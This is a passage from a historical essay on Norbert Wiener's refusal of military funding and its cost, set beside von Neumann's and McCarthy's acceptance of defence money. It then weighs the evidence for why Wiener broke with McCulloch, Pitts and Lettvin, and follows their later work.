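| EDVAC, an electronic computer | Moore School, University of Pennsylvania | Army Ordnance |
| Electronic computer | Institute for Advanced Study and RCA Laboratories, Princeton | Army Ordnance, in part |
| Development of components | National Bureau of Standards | Army Ordnance |
| Electronic computer | National Bureau of Standards | ONR |
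| Electronic computer for a guided-missile flight simulator | MIT Servomechanisms Laboratory | ONR |
| Specifications for an electronic computer | Harvard Computation Laboratory | Navy Bureau of Ordnance |
| Electronic computer, temporarily abandoned in December 1946 | Naval Ordnance Laboratory | Navy Bureau of Ordnance |
| Electronic computer | National Bureau of Standards | Bureau of the Census |

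Curtiss counted only machines with government support, so his list cannot show what share of all computers the military paid for. An editor's note beneath it helps by naming three other planned machines that had no help from the American government, at Eastman Kodak, the University of California and, under Turing's direction, the National Physical Laboratory in England. Of the three, only the California machine was at an American university, and it was across the country from Wiener.

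According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the government dominated electronic computing before 1960 as both funder and customer, and at one stage supplied roughly three-quarters of the field's money. In 1957, 1959 and 1961, the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory listed every electronic stored-program computer in use in the United States, and a large proportion of them served the government or its contractors.

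MIT had a large part in this. The computer for the missile simulator in Curtiss's list was Whirlwind, which Forrester was building a short walk from Wiener's department. It was designed to help with the kind of weapon Wiener had refused to discuss with Boeing. In September 1948 MIT's president wrote to the director of the institute's contracts office about the military and other agencies planning to use high-speed digital computers. He mentioned guided missiles, radar networks, fire control, cryptography and air traffic control, and MIT's responsibility for Whirlwind. In *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers*, Forrester (1948) estimated the staff, money and time such uses would need.

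This money brought trouble, and Redmond (1975) devotes chapters of *Project Whirlwind* to the pressure that ONR put on the project and to what he calls the collision course between the two. The Air Force then took an interest in Whirlwind for air defence, and the machine became the starting point for the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network of computers meant to track enemy bombers from radar reports. According to the National Research Council, SAGE gave early mainframe computers a significant boost. SAGE grew in some ways out of the problem Wiener had worked on in 1940, but he had no part in it.

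Cybernetics itself depended on military funding. Technology and Society quotes Kline's finding that in the 1950s American cybernetics was based in two laboratories funded by the military, RLE at MIT and the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. Anyone who wanted to study the brain as a communication system alongside engineers would probably have ended up in one of them. *Arms and the Man*, in the magazine Dissent, described how this looked to ordinary scientists. Their laboratories had come to depend on defence funds, and the military directly or indirectly subsidized most jobs in science, though nobody was bribing them to work on weapons.

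Wiener came to think that military work was bad for scientists as well as for their possible victims. According to Time's *The Danger of Importance*, he told an audience at Wabash College in Indiana that the scientist's new importance could endanger his intellectual health. Before the war, much of American science had consisted of scholars working alone and sharing their results. Radar and the atomic bomb had then drawn in every available young man, including many who were not yet ready to work on their own. Triclot describes a 1958 article on what Wiener called the "megabuck era," in which he blamed the new science factories for putting researchers under powerful administrators, who divided up the work and kept the parts separate for military secrecy.

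This complaint is more than nostalgia, since a person who sees only one part of a project cannot easily judge its purpose. But it does not apply to all military funding. Reporters could attend the Harvard symposium, and ONR paid for work that scientists could publish. Some of the researchers it funded had considerable freedom, or at least thought they did.

### Von Neumann and McCarthy

Von Neumann did not share Wiener's scruples. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *Paradigms Past* (1998) describes him as one of the minds behind the atomic bomb, game theory and the digital computer. According to the article, he and Wiener briefly considered working together on an ambitious research programme, and personality and politics both contributed to its failure. The dates alone don't show that the Atlantic letter ended the plan, though it appeared only two months after von Neumann's long letter to Wiener about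 the brain.

By early 1947 von Neumann had a computer under construction, partly paid for by the Army, with Goldstine working on its programming. Wiener had no such project, despite his 1940 proposal to Bush. The Army's money did not limit the Princeton machine to weapons work, and Martin Schwarzschild, for example, used it for research in astrophysics. Wiener had recommended Bigelow as the machine's chief engineer after giving up military work himself, so he evidently did not expect his friends to follow his example, at least at that stage.

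John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, defended military patronage more explicitly. He founded the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1960s, and its main supporter was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). In a 1989 interview that Searson (2022) draws on in a history thesis, *The computer got it wrong*, McCarthy recalled that he would send ARPA a detailed proposal and receive a contract with a very short statement of the work. The agency never gave him all the money he asked for, but once it had paid, it "never criticized or attempted to influence what we did with it."

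McCarthy also remembered that this changed in about 1970. ARPA began to ask what his laboratory would do for it in the next two years, and it cut robotics because, as he put it, the agency wanted "things that go bang." In April 1972, during the Vietnam War, Stanford students and faculty invited him to a discussion of war-related research at the university. He replied that he would attend and defend the propriety of the artificial intelligence project.

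Searson doubts that ARPA left McCarthy alone. ARPA decided which proposals to accept, so it influenced the research before funding it. Her examples from the late 1960s include a system that combined a camera with a mechanical hand to sort and stack objects, which McCarthy thought might eventually be faster, stronger or more expendable than a person. There was also work on speech recognition, and a proposal for an automatic laboratory to look for life on Mars. Her general point is sound, but her suggestion that ARPA wanted the mechanical hand for autonomous weapons is only a possibility, and the Mars laboratory had little apparent military use.

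Congress tried to clarify the matter with the Mansfield Amendment, which for fiscal year 1970 barred the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." According to *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, the amendment did not much affect the department's work at Stanford, because most of the contracts active there in February 1971 predated it and already met its requirement. That judgment covers the university's contracts in general and does not settle the case of McCarthy's laboratory, but it suggests that light supervision and military usefulness often went together.

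McCarthy was replying to people who thought military funding would determine what scientists studied, whereas Wiener objected in 1947 that scientists would be putting power into the hands of people he did not trust, even if those people let them choose their own topics. Wiener's later decision to publish freely weakened his objection, because ARPA could read *Cybernetics* as easily as McCarthy's reports. By refusing grants, Wiener avoided working for the military, but he could not prevent it from using his ideas.

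### What the refusal cost him

Technology and Society concludes that Wiener's refusal to do military work in many ways short-circuited his career. The article relies on Kline, who argues that Wiener won less acclaim than he might have if he had continued with military projects. It counts among his "professional snubs" MIT's decision to put Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer, in charge of its new cybernetics research unit instead of Wiener.

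It is doubtful that Wiener was snubbed for the job of laboratory head. The laboratory depended on armed-services contracts and needed a head who was willing to sign them, which Wiener was not. He had also shown no wish to become one of the great administrators he complained about. MIT did not take away his position because of his opinions. According to JTA's *Dr. Wiener, World Famous Scientist, Dies at 69; Was Father of Automation*, he was on its faculty for 42 years and retired as a full professor in 1960. In January 1964, two months before he died, President Johnson awarded him a National Medal of Science.

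He was also able to do research without the military, as when the Rockefeller Foundation paid for his exchanges with Arturo Rosenblueth in Mexico. In 1950 he was looking forward to working with McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin in RLE, so he was evidently willing to benefit from a laboratory that military contracts helped support. This was not hypocritical, since he had refused to do military work but had never promised to avoid facilities the Navy had paid for. Still, his separation from military science was less complete than his public reputation suggested.

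Still, the refusal closed some work to him. He could not have joined Whirlwind or SAGE, or a project like von Neumann's, without breaking his own rule. Secret areas of computing, such as cryptography and fire control, were also out of reach without a security clearance, which he had no reason to hold. The government might not have given him one, since his refusal had interested the FBI, but he did not want the work and never had to find out. He also had no defence contract to pay research students, so he probably had fewer assistants at a time when the military was subsidizing most scientific jobs, though nobody can say how many fewer.

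It is harder to tell how much of this he would have wanted. Triclot argues that Wiener left computing, where most of the funding was military, for a more humane research programme that included artificial limbs for disabled people. Triclot also sees the alliance of cybernetics with biology and the social sciences as partly an escape from the militarization of American science. This explains a good deal, but Wiener had been interested in nerves and muscles since the early 1940s, well before he objected to military work. He had also been close to computing for years without building a computer. His tastes and his conscience both drew him away from the field, and their influence cannot be completely separated.

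The refusal does not seem to have made the general public less receptive to his warnings. The Atlantic's editor introduced him as one of the world's foremost mathematical analysts and called his indignation typical of many American scientists. *Cybernetics* became a best seller the following year, and business managers, many of whom had no objection to military contracts, invited him to speak. If anything, the letter made him better known and harder to accuse of saying what his funders wanted.

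Refusing military work distanced Wiener from the people who were building computers. The main American computer projects went ahead without him between 1947 and 1960, and he used Arthur Samuel's checkers program from IBM as his example of a machine that learned. He had no programmers to help him test how far such a program could escape its maker's control, and in 1960 he made stronger claims about it than he was willing to make in 1964. A group with a computer might have found that he was claiming too much before he published.

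## The break with McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin, and the evidence for its cause

Wiener's refusal of military money kept him away from computer building, but he could still do the work he most wanted to do, on nerves and brains. In 1951 Warren McCulloch and Jerome Lettvin joined Walter Pitts at MIT to do that work with Wiener. Around the end of the year Wiener sent word from Mexico that he was finished with all three. He kept to this until he died in 1964 and apparently never told them why.

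Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman argued in their 2005 biography, *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, that Wiener broke with the group because his wife, Margaret, had told him a false story about its members and one of the couple's daughters. This explanation fits the known facts better than its rivals do, but it depends heavily on one man's recollection, which he passed on about ten years after the event.

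### How the group came to MIT

Most of the first-hand testimony comes from Lettvin, who wrote about the break twice and was one of the people Wiener cut off. In *Warren and Walter*, his essay on McCulloch and Pitts, he describes taking Pitts to meet Wiener in 1943. Wiener skipped the greetings and began explaining something about the ergodic theorem, a result about long-run averages, at a blackboard. After about five minutes Pitts interrupted with an objection, and by the end of the hour the two were deep in argument at a second wall of blackboards. Pitts had left his family as a boy and never spoke to them again, and in Lettvin's view Wiener became the father he had never had.

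Wiener helped Lettvin as well. In his autobiographical essay *Jerome Lettvin* (1998), Lettvin recalls that Wiener got him into MIT after the war as a special student, on condition that he take more than the usual number of courses. Wiener, Pitts and Lettvin often sat together in the office of the historian Giorgio de Santillana, who told fortunes with Tarot cards. Wiener pressed him for a reading every month or so, then protested that the character in the cards was some other mathematician.

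According to his autobiography, Wiener persuaded RLE late in 1950 to take in people who worked on the physiology of nerves. Lettvin wrote in the essay mentioned earlier that Wiener and Jerome Wiesner of RLE invited them together, at Pitts's instigation. The invitation offered research posts without faculty rank to McCulloch, Lettvin and Patrick Wall, a young physiologist at the University of Chicago. McCulloch resigned a full professorship of psychiatry at the University of Illinois to accept, and Wall resigned an associate professorship. Lettvin joked that he gave up nothing, because after almost four years on the staff of a state mental hospital he was becoming nearly as institutionalized as the patients.

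McCulloch wanted to return to New England, but he also had a scientific reason for the move. He had made his name with experiments that mapped connections in the cerebral cortex, and by 1948 the laboratory bored him. He was looking for a logic that would suit the brain better than the strict one he and Pitts had used in 1943. He hoped to learn the mathematics under Wiener and to test his ideas against Wiener's criticism. A man of his standing would hardly have taken a lower post to work with Wiener if they had already been on bad terms.

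There is also no sign of public coolness between Wiener and McCulloch. *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012) reproduces a photograph of the two at a cybernetics congress in Paris in 1951, with the British researchers Ross Ashby and Grey Walter. The photograph is weak evidence, since people who dislike each other may still pose together, but it fits everything else known about the months before the break.

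### The message from Mexico

The accounts agree that Wiener wrote from Mexico to end the collaboration, but they differ on when he wrote, what he sent and who received it. He was there under an arrangement that let him spend part of every other year with Arturo Rosenblueth.

| Account | When | What Wiener sent | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettvin | 1952 | A registered letter from Mexico City | Wiesner |
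| Dyson, in The New York Review of Books | 1951 | An angry letter | The president of MIT |
| Accounts that cite Conway and Siegelman | December 1951 or January 1952 | A telegram | Wiesner |

The disagreement about the year is probably only a matter of weeks. Dyson says that Wiener was fifty-seven at the time. Wiener turned fifty-seven on 26 November 1951, so Dyson's date must fall in the last five weeks of that year. If Wiener wrote in late December, Lettvin would probably have heard the news in January and remembered it as an event of 1952.

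Wiener may also have sent more than one message. In the telegram, he asks Wiesner to inform Pitts and Lettvin that "all connection between me and your projects is permanently abolished" and adds that they are now Wiesner's problem. He was so angry that he might well have followed it with registered letters to Wiesner and the president. That would reconcile all three versions, but it is a guess. Dyson was summarizing a long book and could have mistaken the addressee, and Lettvin was writing more than forty years later.

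It matters whether Wiener wrote to Wiesner or to the president. Writing to Wiesner would have meant withdrawing from a laboratory project, while writing to the president would have been a formal complaint to the employer of McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin, two of whom had just moved from Illinois to take research posts without faculty rank. MIT kept all three on in either case. None of these accounts reports a reason given in the message.

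### The explanation in *Dark Hero*

Historians and some of Wiener's associates had long puzzled over the break by the time Dean (2005) reviewed Conway and Siegelman's biography for The New York Times, in *A Brilliant Mind and an Anguished Life*. Of the two substantial earlier biographies, Steve Heims's (1980) covered Wiener's politics alongside John von Neumann's, and the mathematician Pesi Masani's (1990) covered his science. Conway and Siegelman turned to his private life. After Margaret died in 1989, Wiener's daughters were able to give them free access to his papers and the family records.

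According to their account, Margaret told Wiener in Mexico that young men from McCulloch's circle had seduced one of the couple's daughters some years earlier, while she was staying at McCulloch's house. Wiener believed the story without checking whether it was true, and wrote at once to end the collaboration. None of the reviewers suggests that the accusation had any truth. The authors called it an invention, and they had the help of Wiener's daughters, including the one said to have been seduced, which is some evidence that they were right.

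The reviewers describe Margaret's motive differently. Brown (2006), reviewing *Dark Hero of the Information Age* in Physics Today, reports that she hated McCulloch for his drinking, liberal politics and free way of living, and feared that his company would worsen her husband's depressions. Dean adds that she feared McCulloch would threaten Wiener's prominence at MIT, and that she had already tried to stop the move. Dyson calls her insanely jealous and says she wanted Wiener to herself.

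These motives are compatible, since a wife could think a man both a bad influence and a rival. But they are the least secure part of the explanation, because Dean writes that the authors "theorize" about them, and Margaret never spoke to the authors. The explanation does not need a motive. If she told the story and Wiener acted on it, that explains the break, whether she invented the story out of malice or repeated something she wrongly believed. An outsider could not easily tell which was true fifty years later, and calling her a liar takes more evidence than calling her mistaken.

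### From the dinner table to the biography

Dyson says Margaret made the accusation at a dinner with colleagues in Mexico. Rosenblueth described it to Lettvin and others about ten years later. Lettvin was one of Conway and Siegelman's informants about half a century after the dinner.

Rosenblueth was in some ways a good witness. The Wieners were staying at his house, he had been Wiener's friend and collaborator for many years, and he had no known quarrel with McCulloch's group. But he could not have known from what he saw and heard that the accusation was false, and unless Wiener told him, he could only have inferred that it was the reason for Wiener's message. Dyson mentions several colleagues at the dinner but can point only to Rosenblueth as a source for what Margaret said.

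This troubled Dyson, who had told the story as fact earlier in the same review. He found the evidence against Margaret well documented and apparently convincing, but wrote that it was not the sort that "would convict a murderer in a court of law." He thought it unlikely but possible that Rosenblueth had made the story up for reasons of his own. Rosenblueth died in 1970, so Conway and Siegelman could not question him.

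Dyson does not say what such reasons might have been, but kindness is one possibility. Rosenblueth was a friend of both sides, and Lettvin had lost Wiener's friendship without knowing why, so Rosenblueth might have preferred to give him a version in which Wiener had been deceived. There is no evidence that this was his motive, but his account spared both Wiener and the group and blamed the one person to whom Lettvin had no loyalty.

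Lettvin alluded to the story in his autobiography seven years before Conway and Siegelman's biography came out, so they cannot have given him the idea. He was reluctant to publish it. Under the heading "Walter's Tragedy (Expurgated)," he wrote that his host's account of what happened in Mexico was shameful, that "Wiener himself was as much a victim as we," and that the tale was not worth telling. He did not name Margaret, and his restraint makes it less likely that he was pursuing a grudge against her.

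Lettvin's wording in the essay is less helpful to the biography. He writes that the rift began with "a personal misunderstanding that was manipulated by the Wiener family." A misunderstanding usually starts from a real event that someone took the wrong way, whereas Conway and Siegelman describe an invented story. Lettvin may only have been choosing a polite word, but his own published writing supports no more than the claim that someone in Wiener's family turned Wiener against the group. The rest of the story depends on what Lettvin told other people.

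Lettvin's memory for detail was also imperfect. In his autobiography he calls Wiener's host "Arturo Rosenblith," confusing Rosenblueth with Walter Rosenblith, who had come from Harvard to set up another group at RLE. In both memoirs, Wiener is mourning a young collaborator who had just died when Pitts arrived in 1943. The essay names him as Paley, but Raymond Paley died in 1933. Mistakes like these are normal after so many years. They do not undermine Lettvin's memory of why his friendship with Wiener ended, which mattered far more to him, but they are a good reason not to insist on the registered letter or the year 1952.

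Dyson says that McCulloch never learned the reason for the break, which is hard to reconcile with the dates. If Rosenblueth told Lettvin in about 1961, McCulloch had eight more years to live, and he and Lettvin were close friends in the same laboratory. Lettvin may have kept the story from him, as he later kept it from his readers, and this is easy to believe because the accusation concerned McCulloch's own house. Alternatively, Rosenblueth may have told Lettvin later than Dyson thought, or McCulloch may have known more than the biography indicates.

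### Objections to the biography

In a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in September 2005, Hope Franklin O'Neill, the daughter of Wiener's sister Constance, protested Conway and Siegelman's portrayal of Margaret as a schemer. O'Neill had spent much time in the Wiener household as a girl, had been a classmate of one of the daughters, and had visited Margaret several times in the last decade of her life. She remembered Margaret as a hard-working immigrant who fed her nieces lavishly on many week-long summer visits and looked after a moody and demanding husband. She considered Margaret the most stable member of the family.

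O'Neill was not at the dinner in Mexico, so she could say nothing directly about it, and she admitted that she could not know all that her cousins had experienced. Kindness to one's nieces also does not rule out telling a damaging lie. Her letter is more useful as a criticism of the biographers' method. Dyson had praised them for interviewing most of the surviving witnesses, but she wrote that they had never contacted her or Wiener's two other nieces. She also complained that they quoted the less distinguished members of Wiener's circle at length and his distinguished younger colleagues hardly at all.

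Her criticism has some force on this question. By Dyson's account, Margaret's daughters were not on speaking terms with her, and Lettvin belonged to the group that her alleged story had injured. They were proper people to interview, and their grievances do not make them dishonest. But Margaret was dead, and no informant who took her side appears in any of the reviews. Dyson also noticed this, writing that she had left no friend behind to speak for her, and O'Neill's letter was partly a reply to that sentence.

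The magazine also printed a letter from Heims, below O'Neill's. He complained that Dyson had misrepresented his 1980 book on several points, including the friendship between Wiener and von Neumann. He did not discuss the break, so his letter supports neither side.

The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville, in another review that takes the book's title, *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, says that he knew of dissent from its account of the quarrel. He had also heard "gentle mumblings of dissent" about the book in general from colleagues who had known Wiener. He does not name them or say which part they disputed, so readers cannot weigh their objections. He still found the biography fascinating and recommended it, though he was not convinced that the authors had demonstrated their main theses.

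Glanville's summary of Conway and Siegelman's book allows a rough check on their judgment, because it includes a claim that can be compared with better evidence. One of the grievances he lists from the book is that Wiener's wartime predictor was about ten times as accurate as the rival device from the Bell Laboratories. Galison, however, found its forecasts good for only a couple of seconds. If Glanville has reported the book correctly, Conway and Siegelman were too ready to believe a story in which other people had wronged Wiener. That does not make them wrong about Margaret, but their explanation of the break is also a story in which other people wronged him.

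### Other explanations

Wiener did have an earlier reason to be annoyed with Pitts and Lettvin. In about 1946, while Lettvin was a special student at MIT, Pitts lost one of Wiener's unfinished manuscripts. Lettvin says he took the blame and left for Chicago about a month before the end of term, so Wiener may have held the loss against him. But about four years later Wiener was pressing RLE to take in Lettvin and the others, so he had either forgiven them or decided that it did not matter. The loss could have made him quicker to think badly of Pitts and Lettvin, but it cannot explain why he turned on them when he did, and McCulloch had no part in it.

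A quarrel over research seems an unlikely cause of the break. Lettvin says that between 1944 and 1951 Pitts moved from logic toward the kind of problem that Wiener handled, and that McCulloch came to MIT to be Wiener's pupil in mathematics. The collaboration at RLE had also barely begun, so there had been little time to fall out over its results. Wiener could reasonably have been impatient with Pitts, though, because he had expected great things of him and Pitts had not finished the doctoral dissertation he announced in 1947, on random networks of nerve cells in three dimensions.

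Wiener's refusal to do military work probably does not explain the break. His friends did not share his rule, but that was already true in 1950, when he was urging RLE to hire them. By then Pitts had spent two years of the war with the Kellex Corporation, which worked on the atomic bomb project. After the war, McCulloch had got von Neumann to persuade the Office of Naval Research to give Lettvin $5,000 for laboratory equipment. RLE itself was already funded largely by military contracts.

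No account attributes the break to his public warnings either. He had published *Cybernetics* and the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* before his friends moved, and McCulloch gave up a professorship to join him anyway. The loss of these three allies is therefore no evidence that scientists turned away from Wiener because of what he said about machines. The alleged accusation can hardly have affected his readers at the time, because Lettvin did not hear of it for years and the biography appeared four decades after Wiener's death.

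Wiener's mental health is a more serious candidate for the cause of the break. He had violent mood swings, and Dyson thinks a modern psychiatrist would probably have diagnosed manic depression. His low periods could last for months. But Dyson also says they came more often when Wiener stayed at home, and that travel and conversation with friends kept his spirits up. In Mexico he was away from home and living with one of his closest friends. He could have been depressed there, but the usual pattern makes it less likely, and depression alone would not explain why he singled out these three people and kept working with Rosenblueth.

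Another version blames Margaret without mentioning a false story. The Science Bookstore (2014), a bookseller's blog, describes a rift between her and McCulloch so fierce that she shunned anyone who stayed friends with him, and her husband had to do the same. The post draws on an appreciation of Pitts that Neil Smalheiser published in 2000, five years before *Dark Hero*. If the passage comes from Smalheiser, he blamed Margaret in print before Conway and Siegelman did. But the blogger wrote nine years after their book and may have mixed the two accounts. Smalheiser could also have got the story from Lettvin, in which case it would not be independent evidence.

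### How much of this is established

While in Mexico around the turn of 1951–52, Wiener suddenly ended all relations with McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin, and he never repaired the break. Nobody disputes these points, and Lettvin lived through the events. The surviving accounts make it very likely that the cause was personal, because a quarrel over science or politics would have left some trace in the months when they were all planning to work together.

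Margaret probably told her husband the story. Rosenblueth was well placed to hear it, and nobody has produced a reason for him to lie. The story also accounts for things that the other explanations do not. It would have reached Wiener in Mexico, not at MIT, which fits the place and suddenness of his message. It would have turned him against McCulloch, who owned the house, as well as the younger men. Pitts and Lettvin had both lived with the McCullochs in 1942. Wall had not been part of that household, and Lettvin's list of the people Wiener cut off leaves him out, although he had moved to RLE with them. The accusation would also explain Wiener's silence, since few fathers would have wanted to put such a thing in a letter to a laboratory.

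This good fit is not proof, because a storyteller who already knew when and how Wiener had broken with the group could have shaped the story to match, even unintentionally. A letter from that winter in which either of the Wieners mentioned the accusation would be much better evidence than a recollection ten years old. The claim that Margaret knew the story was false is weaker still, because it concerns her state of mind and comes from people who had good reason to dislike her. Brown finds the case against her compelling but notes that she drops out of the biography after the break, which leaves her influence on the rest of Wiener's career unclear. If she had set out to isolate him, one would expect to hear of other attempts to damage his professional friendships, but the biography's main examples outside this episode concern the family.

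Wiener's own part in the break is less doubtful. He had a habit of cutting ties in writing. He had resigned from the National Academy of Sciences and, in 1945, drafted his resignation from MIT. Dean notes that years of harsh criticism from his father had left Wiener hypersensitive. If he did hear the accusation in Mexico, it would explain his anger that winter, but not why he refused for twelve years to discuss the matter with any of their many mutual friends, or why he never asked the three men if it was true.

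## Who worked with whom after the break

All four men stayed at MIT after the break. McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin had their laboratory at RLE, and Wiener kept his post in the mathematics department and continued to use his office after he retired. The break hurt each man according to how much his work had depended on the others.

### McCulloch's turn to logic

McCulloch had come to MIT partly to learn mathematics from Wiener. According to Aizawa's encyclopedia entry, *McCulloch, Warren Sturgis*, he was also tired of directing some forty people in Chicago and looked forward to working with Lettvin and Pitts. Aizawa dates the move to October 1952 and puts the rift near the end of the negotiations over it. If that is right, McCulloch came to MIT knowing that Wiener would have nothing to do with him. Lettvin, who moved too, dates the move to 1951. But the British physicist Donald MacKay spent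 that year as a guest in McCulloch's Chicago laboratory, which makes the later date more likely for McCulloch himself.

At MIT, McCulloch worked mostly with pencil and paper. In the networks he and Pitts had described in 1943, every cell fired exactly when its inputs required it to. Real nerve cells are less dependable, and McCulloch wanted to know how a brain made of them could still compute reliably. He tried three-valued logics, logics based on probability, and majority logic, in which several cells in effect vote. For example, if three cells each make a mistake one time in ten, independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two make the mistake together. This happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028 of the time, or about one time in thirty-six. Lettvin admired the effort but thought that McCulloch never found a new principle, even in McCulloch's own view.

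McCulloch also had an argument against relying on experiments. A physiologist trying to find out what problem a computer is solving could trace its wiring, send a signal through all the wires on one circuit card, pull a card out, or record the signals on a few wires. These methods help a repairman find a fault, but none of them leads to a theory of what the computer is doing. Physiologists study the brain in the same four ways, so McCulloch concluded that they should first build a model that could do what a brain does and then compare it with the brain. Lettvin thought this was why McCulloch's circle included Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who both devoted themselves to artificial intelligence.

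### The frog's eye

McCulloch was too pessimistic about experiments. His own colleagues soon learned something important by recording from single nerve fibres. The work began with Alex Andrew, a young Scottish visitor who thought experiments on cats barbaric and interested Lettvin in frogs instead. Humberto Maturana, a biologist from Chile, then joined them. He had found that only about 3 per cent of the half-million fibres in a frog's optic nerve have an insulating sheath. Earlier researchers had recorded only from the sheathed fibres, which were easy to record, and so had missed most of what the eye sends to the brain.

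Lettvin and Maturana tried for more than half a year to record from an unsheathed fibre before they succeeded by accident. The usual test for an optic fibre was to switch a light on and off, and this one did not respond. When Maturana reached out to push the electrode further in, the loudspeaker made a noise because the fibre was responding to his moving hand. Tests with small targets showed that it covered a patch of the visual field only 3 to 5 degrees across. The group later found cells that responded to small dark moving objects, such as a fly.

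"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" appeared in 1959 under the names of Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts. McCulloch and Pitts suggested questions for the experiments to answer, and Oliver Selfridge helped write the paper. Selfridge had shared a room in Boston with Pitts and Lettvin after the war and later went into artificial intelligence. According to Lettvin, many physiologists took the findings for speculation until engineers became interested. The paper is now among the most cited in vision science, so the group could evidently do excellent work without Wiener.

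### Pitts's decline

Pitts kept working for a few years. He designed the group's first major study at MIT, which mapped where electric current entered and left a segment of a cat's spinal cord after a nerve signal arrived. Wall and Lettvin did the experiments. An analog computer for the calculations would have taken too long to build, so several people spent nearly a year doing them by hand. The results appeared in 1955, just as researchers were gaining access to the Whirlwind computer.

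Pitts then began studying the sense of smell but lost interest within two or three years. He lived with the McCullochs and then with the Lettvins before moving to a small rented room, where he read constantly and avoided everyone. After about 1958 he wrote nothing except as a favour to Giorgio de Santillana, and he burned his manuscripts, including everything he had done under Wiener. He died in May 1969, four months before McCulloch.

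Lettvin, who knew Pitts better than anyone else, blamed the break for his decline. But Pitts had no contact with his family and had left his dissertation unfinished before Wiener turned on him, and Aizawa calls him "always a troubled individual." The frog work is a less likely cause. It showed that the eye does some of the interpreting he had expected logical networks in the brain to do, which might have disappointed him, but by 1952 he already professed no interest in logical machines and was insisting on facts from the laboratory. The break was probably the worst blow, but Pitts was already in difficulty.

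The break also ended the research that most needed both Wiener and McCulloch. Pitts was studying large networks of randomly connected nerve cells. He claimed that if the signals reaching one edge of such a network stopped changing, the activity at another edge would settle into a stationary time series, a signal whose statistical properties stay the same over time. Wiener's theory of prediction dealt with signals of this kind. In 1951 Pitts wanted Lettvin to isolate a slab of an animal's cortex, leaving its blood supply intact, and to stimulate one edge while recording at the other. Pitts proposed to compare how strongly the two signals varied at each frequency and calculate from this how densely the cells were connected. Lettvin thought the experiment very difficult and the computation a nightmare. He did not understand the mathematics when Pitts showed it to him, and since Pitts destroyed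 his work, nobody can say how good it was.

### Wiener's collaborators

In mathematics Wiener found new partners. He published a two-part theory of prediction with Pesi Masani in 1957 and 1958. The wartime predictor had forecast one signal from its own past, whereas the new theory dealt with several related signals at once. If f and g are two such signals, the forecast of f a seconds ahead has the form

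∫K₁(s)f(t − s)ds + ∫K₂(s)g(t − s)ds,

because the past of g may contain information about the future of f. Wiener also published with E. J. Akutowicz, and he continued to work now and then with Aurel Wintner, a partner since the 1930s. Among engineers, Y. W. Lee had helped to turn his mathematics into practical methods after the war. Wiener's book *Nonlinear Problems in Random Theory* (1958) explained more of it to people in Lee's field.

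His work with physiologists suffered much more. The selected bibliography in Segal's memoir lists sixteen works from 1941 to 1951, and Wiener wrote twelve of them with other people. Five of the twelve had Rosenblueth or McCulloch as a co-author, and Pitts was an author of two of those. Only three of the nine works from 1952 to 1964 are joint, all with the mathematicians Masani and Akutowicz. These figures are rough because the list omits *God and Golem, Inc.* and the 1960 article in *Science*. Wiener was also in his late fifties and sixties, and he spent part of the time writing two volumes of autobiography. But the near disappearance of nerve and muscle research from the list is consistent with his loss of collaborators. The last joint paper with Rosenblueth on the list dates from 1949, so even the partnership that survived the break seems to have become less productive.

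Wiener's shortage of students began before both the break and his refusal to do military work, though the refusal may have prolonged it. Segal lists ten doctoral students, nine of whom had finished by 1940. The tenth, Donald Brennan, finished in 1959.

Wiener seems to have stopped going to the Macy conferences too. Lettvin says that he, McCulloch and Pitts were active in them between 1947 and 1951. The end date is imprecise, since McCulloch chaired the meetings until they ended in 1953 and Pitts spoke at the one in 1952. Still, Wiener is very unlikely to have attended two days of discussion under a chairman he refused to deal with.

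The quarrel did not spread to all of RLE. Walter Rosenblith, who ran the other group there, had attended Wiener's seminar. Husbands and Holland write that Jack Cowan, a young British researcher, joined Rosenblith's laboratory in 1958 and moved to McCulloch's in early 1960 because its research suited him better. Cowan later named both McCulloch and Wiener as major influences, so a student could evidently learn from both without taking sides. After Wiener's death, Rosenblith and Jerome Wiesner, who had kept McCulloch's group on, wrote *From philosophy to mathematics to biology* (Rosenblith and Wiesner, 1966) for a special issue of the American Mathematical Society's bulletin in Wiener's honour. The article is weak evidence of friendship, but Wiesner would have been an odd choice of author if Wiener had also broken with him.

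Wiener was isolated only in his brain research. He had meant to work every day with experimenters on nerves and brains, and after 1952 he had nobody at MIT to replace McCulloch's group. Segal calls him generally extroverted, with many friends, and he was lecturing in Scandinavia with his wife when he died in Stockholm in March 1964. He did worry about what other mathematicians thought of him, but that began long before 1952. His former student Norman Levinson says in *Wiener's Life* that Wiener doubted throughout his career whether his colleagues valued his work, and calls these doubts unwarranted.

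### Did the break end cybernetics as a joint field?

Aizawa writes that the rift kept MIT from becoming the institutional home of what the Macy conferences had begun. Work in cybernetics still continued across several disciplines after the break. The Macy conferences met twice more, with Ross Ashby as a guest in 1952 and Grey Walter in 1953. Much of the British work had never depended on Wiener. In 1949 the neurologist John Bates founded the Ratio Club, a London dining club for biologists, engineers and mathematicians, and he looked for members who, in his words, "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared." McCulloch gave the first talk, and in July 1953 the club devoted a whole meeting to his work.

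Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the transcripts of the Macy conferences, founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958 and brought Ashby there after inviting him in 1960. McCulloch became the first elected president of the American Society for Cybernetics. John von Neumann did less to carry the field on, because his main exchanges with the group came before the break and he died in 1957. In a 1948 lecture he had suggested that the simplest complete description of a brain process might be the process itself, and McCulloch spent years looking for a logic that would meet this difficulty.

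Cybernetics lost its mathematical centre. Lettvin says that from 1952 McCulloch lost interest in continuous processes, the smoothly changing quantities that Wiener's mathematics handled best, and turned to logic. Pitts, who understood both kinds of mathematics, stopped producing work. McCulloch never founded the international cybernetics research centre he had hoped for, though he might not have managed it even if his partnership with Wiener had been happier.

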